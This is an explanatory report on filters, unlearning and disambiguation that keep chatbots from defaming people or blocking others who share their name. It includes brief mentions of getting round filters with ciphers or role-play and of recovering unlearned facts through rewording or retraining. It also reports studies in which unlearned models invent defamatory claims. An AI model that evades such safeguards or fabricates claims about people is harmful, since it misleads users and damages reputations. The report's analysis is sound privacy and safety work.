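Unlike a person filter, a claim filter can work without identifying the person a reply means, as long as the claim is false of everyone with that name. If no Brian Hood went to prison for bribing officials in Indonesia and Malaysia, the software can remove that accusation from a reply about any Brian Hood. An employer who asks about an applicant of that name won't see the false story either, even if the reply gives no town or job. If the claim is true of a namesake, the filter also needs a description of the person. A rule against saying that Jeffery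 Battle levied war would protect the aerospace expert, but without such a description it would also block accurate answers about the convicted man.

Users could get around a claim filter with ciphers or role-play, but Volokh did not consider this a serious problem. Most damage to a reputation comes from people who want accurate information and ask for it directly. Those who work hard to get around a filter probably realise that the result is unreliable.

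Volokh was less convincing on how easy the filter would be to build. He doubted that a company whose model scores near the 90th percentile on the bar exam could claim it couldn't check a reply for one person's name and one accusation. But an exam score is weak evidence of how often such a check would be wrong over millions of replies. Volokh accepted that a company might prove that a filter would make too many errors for the law to require one. He also thought that companies should not have to investigate when a credible source makes an allegation and the person denies it.

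### 1,000 mentions of Brian Hood

Suppose ChatGPT is about to produce 1,000 replies that mention "Brian Hood". In this invented example, 400 are about the former mayor and 600 are about other people with that name. Of the 400 about the former mayor, 40 repeat the false bribery story.

The person filter flags 90 percent of the replies about the mayor, whether or not they contain the accusation, and wrongly flags 5 percent of those about namesakes. The claim filter stops 34 of the 40 accusations. It also mistakenly stops 12 true replies about how the mayor reported the bribery and three about a namesake who lectures on corruption.

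| Filter (invented numbers) | Replies about the mayor caught | Replies about the mayor missed | False accusations missed | Replies about namesakes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name block | 400 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Person filter | 360 | 40 | 4 | 30 |
| Claim filter | 46 | 354 | 6 | 3 |

Of the 354 replies in the claim filter's "missed" column, 348 were accurate and should have passed. Which column matters depends on what the protected person asked for. If Guido Scorza wanted OpenAI to erase his data, a filter that lets through most replies about him has failed. Hood objected to one story, and for him the person filter would remove 324 harmless replies to stop 36 accusations.

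Both narrower filters let through some accusations that the name block would have stopped. This is the main argument for the name block, but the block also stops 600 replies about people who had nothing to do with the complaint.

### Moving the threshold

The person filter scores each reply between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the mayor, and blocks replies that score above a threshold. The results in the previous table assume a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold blocks more replies about the mayor, but also more replies about other people with the same name.

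| Threshold (invented numbers) | Replies about the mayor missed | False accusations missed | Replies about namesakes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 140 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 4 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 180 |
| 0 (same as a name block) | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Each step towards zero loses more harmless replies than the one before. Moving from 0.7 to 0.3 stops three more accusations but loses 177 more harmless replies, 150 about namesakes and 27 about the mayor. Moving from 0.3 to zero stops one more accusation and loses another 429 harmless replies.

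A provider may still choose zero. Frazier and Volokh discussed this incentive in connection with Section 230, the American law that generally protects websites from liability for what users post. Without that protection, Volokh explained, a website that received a complaint would weigh one user's annoyance against legal bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and would usually delete the post. People willing to sue could then get true criticism removed. Volokh does not think Section 230 covers text a company's own model generates, so a chatbot provider would face the same choice.

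Suppose one accusation in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs $300,000 to defend. Each accusation then costs the provider $30 on average. If each lost reply costs the provider one cent by annoying customers, the last step in the table saves it $30 and costs it $4.29. If each lost reply also costs a user 25 cents' worth of time, users lose about $107, which the provider doesn't pay. A full comparison would also include the harm to Hood, which the provider doesn't pay for unless he sues.

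A complaint can increase a company's legal risk. The activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google alleges that the company kept publishing false statements about him after its executives and lawyers knew of them. Volokh (2025) thought this, if proved, might be enough to show actual malice, although he described his broader argument about notice as tentative in *Large Libel Models?*. In a review that Volokh quoted in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, John Goldberg, a tort law expert at Harvard, agreed with Volokh that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional platforms.

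The risk may be smaller than it looks to a company's lawyers. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, concluded that early results favor AI developers, citing OpenAI's victory over the radio host Mark Walters. Volokh also argued that a company that takes reasonable steps to block a known falsehood should not be liable for knowing defamation, even if some versions get through. If courts adopted that rule, a provider could choose 0.7 without treating each of the four missed accusations as a case it might lose.

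### Privacy Filter and MemJoin

There is little direct evidence on how well software can protect one person without affecting others who share their name. Two pieces of work from 2026 tested related tasks, but neither was designed for this one.

The first is Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal data in text so that other software can mask it. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), it uses the words on both sides of each token to label eight kinds of data, including private people's names, addresses and phone numbers. Users can adjust it to mask more or less, with the same trade-off as moving a threshold.

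Privacy Filter can label a name as belonging to a private person, but it can't indicate which person. If it replaced ChatGPT's list, it could even mask the wrong person's name. Jonathan Turley is a public figure, so the model should usually leave his name alone, but it should mask the name of a private student called Jonathan Turley on a class list.

The model identified names more accurately when a short clue came just before them. It found 99.4 percent of those names, and 91.2 percent of what it labelled as names was correct. Without a clue, those figures fell to 88.5 and 78.2 percent. In another test, the text introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number itself only much later. The model missed more of these numbers as the gap between them and the code word grew. A person filter could have similar trouble with a long document that describes someone on page one and names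 him again on page five.

The closest test to a person filter used invented legal questions and medical consultations, in which the model was meant to mask only the author's own data. Without extra training, Privacy Filter's precision, the share of masked tokens that should have been masked, was 41.4 percent, largely because it also masked other people's data. Precision rose to 88.8 percent after training on one percent of the available examples, and to 96.3 percent after training on ten percent. So a small amount of training can teach a model to mask one person's data in a text and leave other people's visible. But an author is easy to recognise from words like "I" and "my", which would not help to distinguish between two men called Brian Hood.

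De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the model may miss uncommon names, initials, names with honorifics, and names that follow regional conventions. It may also mask public entities when the context is ambiguous, or misplace the start or end of a name in long or messy documents. Its rules can't be changed while it is running, so adding a new kind of entry requires more training. The model card recommends human review in sensitive settings, including law, education and human resources.

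The second study, *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested what is lost when part of a reply is removed. Its 288 invented cases, called MemJoin, involve chatbots that remember earlier conversations. In one case, separate conversations together reveal that a user attends a counselling programme at a particular clinic on a particular date. The user then asks for something ordinary, like a packing list, and the researchers check whether the answer reveals the appointment.

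The researchers' output filter used a second model, which received each answer and information about what the task allowed. The model could keep the answer, delete exact passages, or replace it with a refusal. The researchers compared this filter with masking personal details before the chatbot read them. They counted a case as disclosed if at least two of three answers gave away the whole secret.

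| Memory system and method | Cases disclosed, before and after | Answers refusing all or part of the task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem, output filter | 13.9% → 0% | 7.2% → 7.9% |
| A-Mem, masking details first | 13.9% → 0% | 7.2% → 26.9% |
| MemGPT, output filter | 11.1% → 0.3% | 10.0% → 13.0% |
| MemGPT, masking details first | 11.1% → 0% | 10.0% → 33.9% |

The 0.3 percent is a single case. The output filter added about six refusals among 864 answers for A-Mem and 26 for MemGPT, far fewer than masking did. Masking also reduced the share of tasks the chatbot completed from about 20 to 5 percent with A-Mem and from 18 to 7 percent with MemGPT, while the output filter raised it to about 28 percent with both systems. Most of that gain came from tasks that required leaving out unrelated personal information, and tasks judged on their content showed no similar improvement.

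This supports removing a passage after the chatbot has written it instead of hiding everything that might be sensitive. The evidence is limited because the cases were invented, language models graded the answers, and a single small model wrote the answers in these comparisons. The study also did not include people who share a name, so it can't show how often the filter would have blocked a namesake.

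In another MemJoin test, the researchers replaced names and other identifiers that linked separate records in 207 cases, but left the sensitive facts visible. With MemGPT, disclosures fell from 15.0 to 1.9 percent. A shared name seems to be a strong cue for a model to combine records, which may also be why the two Jeffery Battles were treated as one person.

### What search engines remove

Search engines in Europe have handled requests to remove results for people's names for more than a decade. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, objected that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property over unpaid debts. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people could ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name, even if the pages were lawful and stayed online. The search engine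 must weigh the request against the public's interest in the information, which is usually stronger when the person has a public role.

This process, called delisting, is much narrower than a name block. The person identifies particular pages, which then disappear from searches that use the person's name but can still be found through other searches. If an Irish accountant called Brian Hood had an old debt notice delisted, a search for "Brian Hood" would still show pages about the Australian mayor, whereas a name block is more like removing every result for "Brian Hood".

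A chatbot provider can't directly copy Google's process for delisting pages, because a generated answer has no fixed address. Someone who asks Google to delist a page can send a link, and an employee can open it and see which Brian Hood the page describes. ChatGPT may word the bribery story differently each time, and may not produce it at all when an employee checks, so the provider has to recognise the story in answers that haven't been generated yet.

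Delisting also leaves the original page available to anyone who looks for it another way. If a filter removes a correct sentence from a chatbot's reply, that sentence may not exist anywhere else. Google delists pages only from search results for a name, whereas a chatbot writes names in letters, translations and class lists, where nobody is researching the person.

Some of the procedure could still be useful. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the same court ruled that people who ask for delisting because a page is false must show that it is manifestly inaccurate. They need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and don't have to win a lawsuit first. That would be a sensible standard for complaints about chatbots, since Hood could easily have sent OpenAI news reports of his role as a whistleblower.

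### A more precise list entry

Reuben Binns called in The Wall Street Journal for making shared names unique. A company could do this within its own list by pairing a name with a description of one person and a disputed claim. For example, OpenAI could have recorded the following entry for Hood.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Names | Brian Hood, Mr Hood |
| Person | Former mayor of Hepburn Shire, Australia, who reported bribery at a banknote-printing company |
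| Disputed claim | He took part in the bribery or went to prison for it |
| Statements to allow | He reported the bribery; ChatGPT once accused him falsely |
| Evidence | The question, ChatGPT's reply, and news reports of his real role |
| Action | Remove the sentences that make the claim |
| Review date | Six months later, or when a new model replaces the current one |

The person who complains would provide some of this information. The James Madison Institute (2025), an American think tank, proposed that a notice should include the exact prompt and output, explain why the claim is false and defamatory, and give enough context to verify this. Under its proposal, a company could be liable if it then failed to act reasonably. The exact prompt is a useful start, but the company should also try different wordings, because the same story can appear in answers to other questions.

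Describing a person means storing more data about them, so the company should keep only what it needs. Hood's former office is public and probably enough to identify him. For Holmen, who has no public role, a home town might be enough, and there would be no reason to record anything about his sons.

When the filter finds the claim, it should remove the sentences that contain it and leave the rest of the reply. It then has to check what is left, because the next sentence may still imply the claim. For example, "He was released after two years" would still suggest that he went to prison. If too little remains to make sense, the filter could have the model write a new answer without the claim.

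The user should also see a truthful explanation, such as "We removed a statement about a person named Brian Hood because we have evidence that it is false." The user then knows that something is missing without seeing the accusation repeated. But the explanation also reveals that the name is on a list, which conflicts with the CNIL's advice to keep such lists secret. A person who cares more about privacy could choose a vaguer message, such as one saying that the company removed a passage under its privacy rules.

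The message should include a link for appeals. A user could report that the filter had removed a true statement, and a namesake could report that it had confused him with someone else. An employee should then be able to read the removed passage, correct the entry and restore the text. Appeals would also help protect against people who use complaints to hide accurate criticism.

The person a filter protects needs a right of appeal too, and can't use it without knowing that their name is on the list. Jonathan Zittrain never asked for a block, and OpenAI could have learned whether he wanted one if it had told people before adding their names.

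Every entry should have an expiry date. MRC Free Speech America still got an error for Turley's name two years after he complained. On the expiry date, the company can turn the filter off in a private test and ask the current model a few hundred varied questions about the person. If none of 300 answers contains the accusation, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the model makes it in fewer than 1 percent of answers to such questions. That may be low enough to delete the entry and its personal details, although the company might reasonably want a much larger test for an accusation as serious as murder.

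## Training a model to forget or decline to discuss one person

Instead of using a filter, which leaves the language model unchanged, a company could change the model itself. Unlearning adjusts a trained model's parameters to make it less likely to reproduce chosen information, such as facts about one person. Refusal training adjusts them so that the model declines to answer questions about that person. Researchers often treat refusal training as a kind of unlearning because both use the same basic objective.

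### An objective with two parts

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the common form of this objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*L*(θ) = average of *f*(*x*, *y*; θ) over *F* + λ × average of *r*(*x*, *y*; θ) over *R*

Training searches for the parameters that make *L* as small as possible.

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- *F* is the forget set, a collection of questions and answers about the person to be forgotten.
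- *R* is the retain set, a collection of examples of what the model should keep.
- *x* is a question and *y* is its answer.
- *f* is the forget loss, which measures how far the model still is from the desired forgetting.
- *r* is the retain loss, which rises when the model gets worse on the retain set.
- λ sets how much keeping counts relative to forgetting.

Gradient ascent uses the simplest forget loss, log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the answer *y* to the question *x*. Cutting *p* from 0.9 to 0.001 lowers this loss from about −0.1 to −6.9. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, training can keep pushing *p* down until the model writes gibberish. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces this problem by pushing less as the ratio of *p* to the original model's probability approaches zero. A third method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal response to the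 questions in *F*. In refusal training, the loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability of a refusal.

Namesakes affect this formula only if *R* includes questions about them. Otherwise, the objective doesn't directly penalize the model for forgetting them or refusing to discuss them too.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes making a model forget a person as significantly harder than making it forget particular passages, because facts about one person are connected to facts about others. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses the example of Jackie Chan. The model should stop reproducing any fact about him, however someone phrases the question, and still write correctly about everything else.

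### The people in *Learning to Refuse*

*Learning to Refuse* was an early attempt to protect real people by changing a model. The researchers took short biographies of 2,492 people from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on these questions and kept the 466 people for whom it got at least 80 percent right. The model then had to refuse questions about a tenth of them, roughly 47 people, and keep answering questions about the others. Its polite refusals would have set off ChatGPT's filter. The researchers used half of each person's questions for training and half for testing.

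For each training question about a protected person, the researchers replaced the answer with one of 100 refusals containing that person's name. They compared this with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO), training the model to say "I don't know", and a preference method that favors "I don't know" over the true answer.

The forget score is the percentage by which the model's accuracy on protected people fell. The retain score is the percentage of its original accuracy on other people that it kept. In these results, the retain loss penalised the model for drifting from its original answers.

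| Method | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Nonsense output | Nonsense output |
| NPO | 30.3 | 87.6 |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 22.5 | 87.4 |
| "I don't know" answers | 96.2 | 52.0 |
| Refusals containing the name | 93.7 | 67.8 |

Name-based refusals had the best average, but their retain score was 67.8, meaning accuracy fell by about a third for people the model was not meant to forget. When the researchers instead trained the model on correct answers about the retained people, the forget score was 81.1 and the retain score was 76.3. Without any retain loss, the scores were 100 and 0.06 because the model answered almost nothing about anyone.

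When the researchers reduced the forget set to 1 percent of the 466 people, about five, the retain score fell to 28.5. This is worrying because a company may have only one complaint to deal with. However, the researchers had limited the number of retained examples to the number of forgotten ones, so the training included few examples of people the model could still discuss. A company could use many more, which would probably improve the score.

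### Whether the refusals depend on the name alone

The refusals in *Learning to Refuse* very probably depend on the name, because the researchers created extra training questions by swapping names. They replaced the name in "What is Robert Burns's nationality?" with that of Darrell Hammond, a protected person, and trained the model to refuse. When they put a retained person's name into a question about someone else, they trained the model to answer as it originally would have. The name was therefore the only reliable sign of whether to refuse.

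Some of the swapped questions must also have contained details that fitted the original person but not the protected one, and the model had to refuse these too. A question about a namesake is much the same, since it combines a protected person's name with details of somebody else's life. This training would teach the model to ignore the details that could distinguish a namesake from the protected person.

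The researchers did not test namesakes, so this is an inference. All the training examples were questions about a person, so it is also unclear how the model would handle a greeting or a CV. If it learned to refuse only such questions, a namesake could still get help with a job application, which would be an improvement on ChatGPT's name block.

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) sets two practical requirements for forgetting a person, one of which is that the model does not output the "target entity". Applied strictly to a name, this would amount to a name block inside the model. But the paper's general definition makes an exception for information that the user has already put in the prompt. A model that followed this exception could work on a namesake's CV, because his details would already be in the prompt.

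### Information that comes back

A model can stop answering a direct question and still contain the information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested 19 unlearning methods on private details in emails that regulators had released from Enron, an American energy company. They trained a small Llama model on the emails, made it unlearn some of the details, and then tried to recover them by asking directly, by including a few examples in the prompt, and by training the model further on 50 examples.

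| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| "I don't know" training | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |

The model in the last row is the ideal because it never had the private details. It still reached 13.1 percent, perhaps because a model, like a person, can often guess a work email address from a name. Gradient ascent and NPO looked almost perfect on direct questions, but further training recovered nearly as much as before unlearning. RMU resisted this recovery far better, but it reduced the score on retained news questions from 27.4 to 8.4.

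Training the model to answer "I don't know" had no useful effect in the first test. In a second test, on the birth dates and birthplaces of fictitious authors, it cut direct recovery to zero, but further training then brought back 27 percent.

Ordinary ChatGPT users can't retrain the model, but OpenAI can, and doing so might accidentally undo the forgetting. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models trained to forget certain authors produced their names again after further training on text that resembled the forgotten questions only in phrasing. A company would therefore need to retest the forgetting after every update.

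Rewording a question can also bring information back. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) made two 8-billion-parameter models unlearn Elon Musk and then asked about him without using his name. Each question gave one fact about "the subject" and asked which of several other facts belonged to the same person. One question linked the Hyperloop to Neuralink. The researchers used only questions the models had answered correctly before unlearning.

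After NPO, the overlap score between the Qwen model's answers to direct questions and the correct answers fell from 0.31 to 0.11. The model still got 65 percent of the nameless questions right, and Musk's name appeared in its written reasoning 92 percent of the time. The other two methods left about as many or more of his facts accessible on nameless questions, but this is less surprising because they barely reduced the overlap on direct questions.

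The Llama model did worse on the nameless questions, getting 35 to 40 percent right. But it forgot Musk partly by losing knowledge it should have kept. Its accuracy on related people and companies fell from 100 percent to between 37 and 52 percent.

These results suggest that the forgetting was tied largely to Musk's name. If so, people could still get information about the protected person by describing him, and the model might fail to answer questions about others who share his name.

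Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, had more success with a narrower task. They tried to make models forget particular subjects, including Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, while keeping other facts about the same people. This is closer to what Hood wanted than erasing a whole person. To test this, the researchers used direct questions, reversed questions and indirect ones that never named the subject, and counted a fact as forgotten only if none of the wordings revealed it.

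Before unlearning, a small Llama model revealed 95 percent of the facts when asked about each in several wordings, counting a fact as revealed if at least one wording worked. The researchers' own method, JensUn++, reduced this to 3 percent, while the average score on retained questions fell only from 53.2 to 51.6. NPO, another unlearning method, left 29 percent and lowered the retained score to 43.3. After JensUn++, questions in French or Spanish, role-play and other tricks recovered no more facts. The method did worst on the material closest to the forgotten subjects, where the score fell from 44.0 to 38.7.

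Peleg and colleagues trained the model to forget four subjects one after another, and the first three stayed forgotten. This is encouraging, but a large company might receive far more than four requests.

### The word "Challenger"

Peleg and colleagues also came closest to testing a shared name. One of their subjects was the 1986 Challenger disaster, and they asked the models unrelated questions containing the word "Challenger", such as how deep the ocean's Challenger Deep is. When the training data didn't include questions like these as examples to retain, most methods did worse on them. The score fell from 70 to 42 with one method and to 56 with RMU, but stayed at 70 with JensUn++.

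Some models could not even identify which letter in "Challenger" repeats first. RMU disrupted answers whenever the word began with a capital letter but not when it was in lower case, so it worked almost like a string match built into the model's parameters.

A broader set of training data, which included unrelated uses of the word in the retain set, improved most methods. A company could do the same for people by including questions about several Brian Hoods. But an ocean trench and a space shuttle are very different, whereas two people with the same name both have birthplaces, jobs and families, and users ask about them in similar words.

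### The missing same-name test

None of these studies reports a test in which the model must forget one person and keep answering about another with the same name, and no such test appears to exist elsewhere. The studies do test people with different names, but those tests can't distinguish a model that has learned to refuse whenever it sees "Brian Hood" from one that has learned to refuse only when the question concerns the former mayor.

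| Question about | Model that refuses the name | Model that refuses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, the former mayor | Refuses | Refuses |
| Jonathan Turley | Answers | Answers |
| Brian Hood, an electrician | Refuses | Answers |
| The former mayor, without his name | Answers | Refuses |

Both models get perfect scores on the first two rows, which are the ones *Learning to Refuse* tested. The third row is the one that matters to a namesake. ShadowBench tested something like the fourth row and found behaviour closer to the first model's.

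Training a model to forget one person may also damage what it knows about others with the same name. *GONE* (2026) and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) both found that unlearning did the most damage to retained material that the model represented as similar to the forgotten material. A model may represent two people with the same name as similar, although it could represent them differently if their lives are very different.

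*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) helps explain the problem by examining when a small change to a model's parameters can achieve enough forgetting without worsening performance on the material to be retained. In its analysis, φ is the angle between the direction of change that most quickly harms performance on the forget set and the one that most quickly harms performance on the retain set. If φ is less than 90 degrees, a training step that leaves the retain set unharmed can achieve at most sin φ times the forgetting of an unrestricted step of the same size. That limit is about 17 percent at 10 degrees and zero at 0 degrees, while at 90 degrees no forgetting is lost.

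Questions about two Brian Hoods share a name and perhaps most of their wording, so φ may well be small. Nobody seems to have measured it. The limit also applies to each step separately, and many steps could reach a point where the two sets conflict less.

Family and social connections may be a poor guide to who else a model forgets. When Chen and colleagues had a model unlearn some people's details, it forgot other people's details about as thoroughly. The strength of this effect on each person was almost uncorrelated with the email network (−0.05) but strongly correlated with how similarly their records changed the model's parameters (0.73). A company therefore couldn't find the affected people just by looking for the protected person's colleagues.

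A same-name test would not be hard to build. *Namesakes* (2021), a dataset of Wikipedia and news texts, already covers people and places with identical or similar names and labels which mentions refer to the main subject. Researchers could pick pairs of people a model answers questions about accurately, make it forget one person in each pair, and measure its accuracy on the other. They should ask with and without a distinguishing detail, because even a careful reader could not tell which man "Who is Jeffery Battle?" refers to.

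Such pairs would cover only people the model already has some information about. Most namesakes are private individuals about whom it has no information to lose. A test for them should supply their details in the prompt and check whether the model still writes letters for them and sorts lists that include their names.

### Forgetting and invention

Training ChatGPT to forget true facts about Hood might not stop it from accusing him of bribery, and could make the accusation more likely. Suppose that when someone asks about Hood's part in the scandal, a model generates the true answer, that he reported it, 60 percent of the time. It generates the false answer that he went to prison for bribery 10 percent of the time, and something else 30 percent of the time. If unlearning reduces the true answer to 1 percent, the other answers must make up the remaining 99. If they grow in proportion, the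 false accusation rises from 10 to about 25 percent.

These numbers are invented, but Peleg and colleagues observed a real case of the same kind. They asked models that had unlearned Britney Spears's conservatorship about a widely reported incident in 2007. The correct answer was that she had shaved her head. One model's answer was child abuse allegations, and another's was a leaked sex tape. A person who asked to have embarrassing but true facts removed could have them replaced with defamatory claims.

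Many tests would count an invented answer about the person as a success. In *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, the goal is a relevant answer about the forgotten person that contains no correct facts. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) counts information as recovered only when the reference answer appears in the reply, so a false answer scores as well as an honest refusal. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) has a better standard, with a separate requirement that the model admit it doesn't know rather than fabricate an answer.

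Models trained to forget a subject rarely decline to discuss it without further training. Gu and colleagues found that after unlearning with a method called RMU, a model declined or expressed uncertainty on only 1.4 percent of questions about the forgotten biology, slightly less often than before. Training it to say "I don't know" raised this to 63 percent, but when the researchers asked again, it declined both times on only 26 percent of the questions. Their own method, which steers the model's internal state towards one associated with refusal, reached 61 percent the first time and 45 percent both times. Combined with a different unlearning method, it reached 64 and 63 percent. The questions were about biology, so the figures may not apply to questions about people.

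Unlearning can also create false statements about people whose information the model was supposed to keep. *MLLMEraser* (2025) gives the example of a retained person who lived in Munich, but whom different models placed in Zurich, Toronto or Malmö after unlearning other people. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) describes a model that gave a retained person's college as the University of British Columbia, apparently because the person lived in Vancouver. Neither mistake is serious, but a company that unlearned one person in response to a complaint about false statements could cause new ones about someone else.

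A company could put the false accusation in the forget set, so that training makes the model less likely to write "Hood went to prison for bribery" without changing the true account. This fits Hood's complaint much better. The forget set would have to cover many wordings of the accusation, as a claim filter does, and none of these studies tested this approach on an invented story about a real person. Refusal training has an advantage here because it gives the model something definite to write instead of the accusation, provided the model still refuses when asked a second question.

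### Compared with an output filter

The clearest advantage of changing the model is that the change applies wherever a company offers the model, whereas OpenAI's filter worked in ChatGPT but not in the API. This matters even more for models that people can download and run themselves, because they can leave out a filter. But the Enron results show that they can also train the model further and recover much of what it had apparently forgotten.

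Training a model to decline would also be much less disruptive for users than ChatGPT's filter, which deleted the reply and ended the chat. A model that declines can say which part of a request it won't answer, complete the rest, and continue the conversation. If it avoided only biographical questions about Brian Hood, it could still sort a teacher's class list that included the name.

Gu and colleagues' refusal method took about six minutes on two graphics processors, while standard "I don't know" training took three and a half hours. Their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other unlearning experiments described here used models of roughly that size or smaller. The computation required and the side effects could be quite different in a model as large as ChatGPT's.

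A filter is easier to check and reverse than training. An employee can check a filter by reading its list of names, but nobody can tell from a model's parameters that it will refuse to discuss an electrician called Brian Hood. OpenAI could presumably lift the block on David Mayer by deleting an entry. If it had trained the model to refuse to discuss him, it would have had to train the model again or return to an earlier copy. Returning to an earlier copy could also restore the false stories about anyone it had protected since.

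## Checking sources and asking which person is meant

Name blocks, claim filters and unlearning all start with a list of people or statements, so they do nothing about a false story that nobody has reported yet. A company can instead make its chatbot less likely to say false things about anyone by having it identify which person a question is about, answer from sources about that person, and decline to answer if it has none. ChatGPT partly adopted this approach when it began to search the web for people, which seems to have stopped the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

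### Two people called David Mayer

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "Is David Mayer still teaching?" One David Mayer was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. Another, invented for this example, teaches piano in Ohio. A chatbot that doesn't check which man the parent means could find the historian's obituary and reply that David Mayer has died, and the piano teacher might lose a pupil.

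A careful chatbot would first check whether several people have the name. *mimeo* (2026) describes a program that does this before collecting an expert's published work, to avoid combining, say, an economist and a basketball coach. It runs one web search and has a language model judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the program asks the user to pick a person, or stops if no user is present. But the search might miss someone with little online presence, such as a piano teacher with no website.

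The conversation may already show which David Mayer the parent means. If they have mentioned scales and a recital, they probably mean the piano teacher. The chatbot can then search for "David Mayer piano teacher Ohio" instead of the name alone, which should bring up fewer pages about the historian.

It then has to decide which person each page describes.

| Source (invented) | Details it gives | Person |
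|---|---|---|
| Obituary | Theatre historian, Manchester, died in 2023 | The historian |
| Music school's staff page | Piano teacher, Ohio, lessons on Tuesdays | The piano teacher |
| Forum post | "David Mayer retired years ago" | Unknown |

The forum post should stay out of the answer because nothing in it points to either man. By contrast, the standard prompt in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a study of matching records about people and organisations, tells a language model to treat two records as the same entity unless it finds a contradiction between them. This worked well on the study's own records, where the small model GPT-5 Nano scored about 95 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of true matches found. But the same rule would match the forum post to both men, because the post contradicts neither the obituary nor the staff page.

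Letting a model answer "unsure" prevents some errors, but not all. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) gave two Claude models 372 pairs of similar author names, chosen because they were hard to tell apart, along with paper titles and shared coauthors. The models agreed on only 157 pairs, and for 96 of those both answered "unsure". Both were confident that seven pairs each referred to a single person, but they were wrong about at least one. Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim are different researchers, but their shared coauthors misled both models. A second model is therefore a weak check if it relies on the same misleading clue as the first.

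If the parent has given no clue about which David Mayer they mean, the chatbot should ask whether it is the historian in Manchester or the piano teacher in Ohio. It could also answer for both men in two sentences, which would be quicker if they are the only candidates and there is nothing sensitive to say about either. If the parent means a third David Mayer and the search finds nothing about him, the chatbot should say that it found nothing, and not conclude that he has stopped teaching.

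### Jeffery Battle and Ashley MacIsaac

Searching the web can also lead to mix-ups, because the results for a name can include pages about different people who share it. In two lawsuits, people alleged that a search engine's AI summary had attributed someone else's crimes to them.

Jeffery Battle, the aerospace expert whose case Volokh described, sued Microsoft in a Maryland federal court. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023) gives the filing date as 7 July 2023. He asked for money and for Microsoft to remove the false information from Bing's results. The other man in Bing's merged summary, Jeffrey Leon Battle, belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*.

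His complaint, which the law firm BCLP quotes, alleged that the summary linked to the other man's Wikipedia page. If so, Bing cited a source that may have been accurate about him. A link lets a careful reader discover the mistake but does not prevent the software from making it.

The two men spell their first names differently, which is easy to overlook. Akin Gump's own summary of the lawsuit spells both as "Jeffrey".

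No court has decided whether Microsoft defamed Battle. BCLP reports that on 23 October 2024 the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration at Microsoft's request and put the case on hold. No result of the arbitration appears to be public.

Ashley MacIsaac, an award-winning fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada, said he learned of a similar error in December 2025, when a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and cancelled his concert. He sued in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. According to Global News' *Alleged defamation*, he claimed the summary had falsely stated that he was on the national sex offender registry and had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child online and assaulting a woman.

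MacIsaac said the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. He argued that Google was responsible for the defective design of its summaries. The Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reported that he also held it responsible for their "foreseeable republication". Google had said in December that when its summaries misinterpret web pages, it uses those cases to improve the system. In the reported statement, Google did not explain what had gone wrong in his case.

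Ridder reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* that MacIsaac dropped the lawsuit on 29 July 2026 and that neither he nor Google immediately commented. No court had tested his claims. The withdrawal doesn't show whether Google paid him, he gave up or something else happened.

If MacIsaac's explanation is right, the software confused two people who shared only a surname, whereas ChatGPT's name blocks all required a closer match. A block on "Ashley MacIsaac" would have stopped the accusation along with every other answer about him, and he is a working musician who needs concert organisers to find him.

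### Questions about people who share a name

Researchers have given models a question and several documents about different people with the same name to test how often the models confuse those people. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) contains 36,098 such questions, built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people, places and things a name can refer to.

The researchers sorted the answers into five types. A complete answer gives every correct fact and says which person or thing each one describes, while a partial answer does this for only some of them. An ambiguous answer gives one fact without saying which person it describes. A merged answer mixes up facts about several people. In the fifth type, the model gives no answer.

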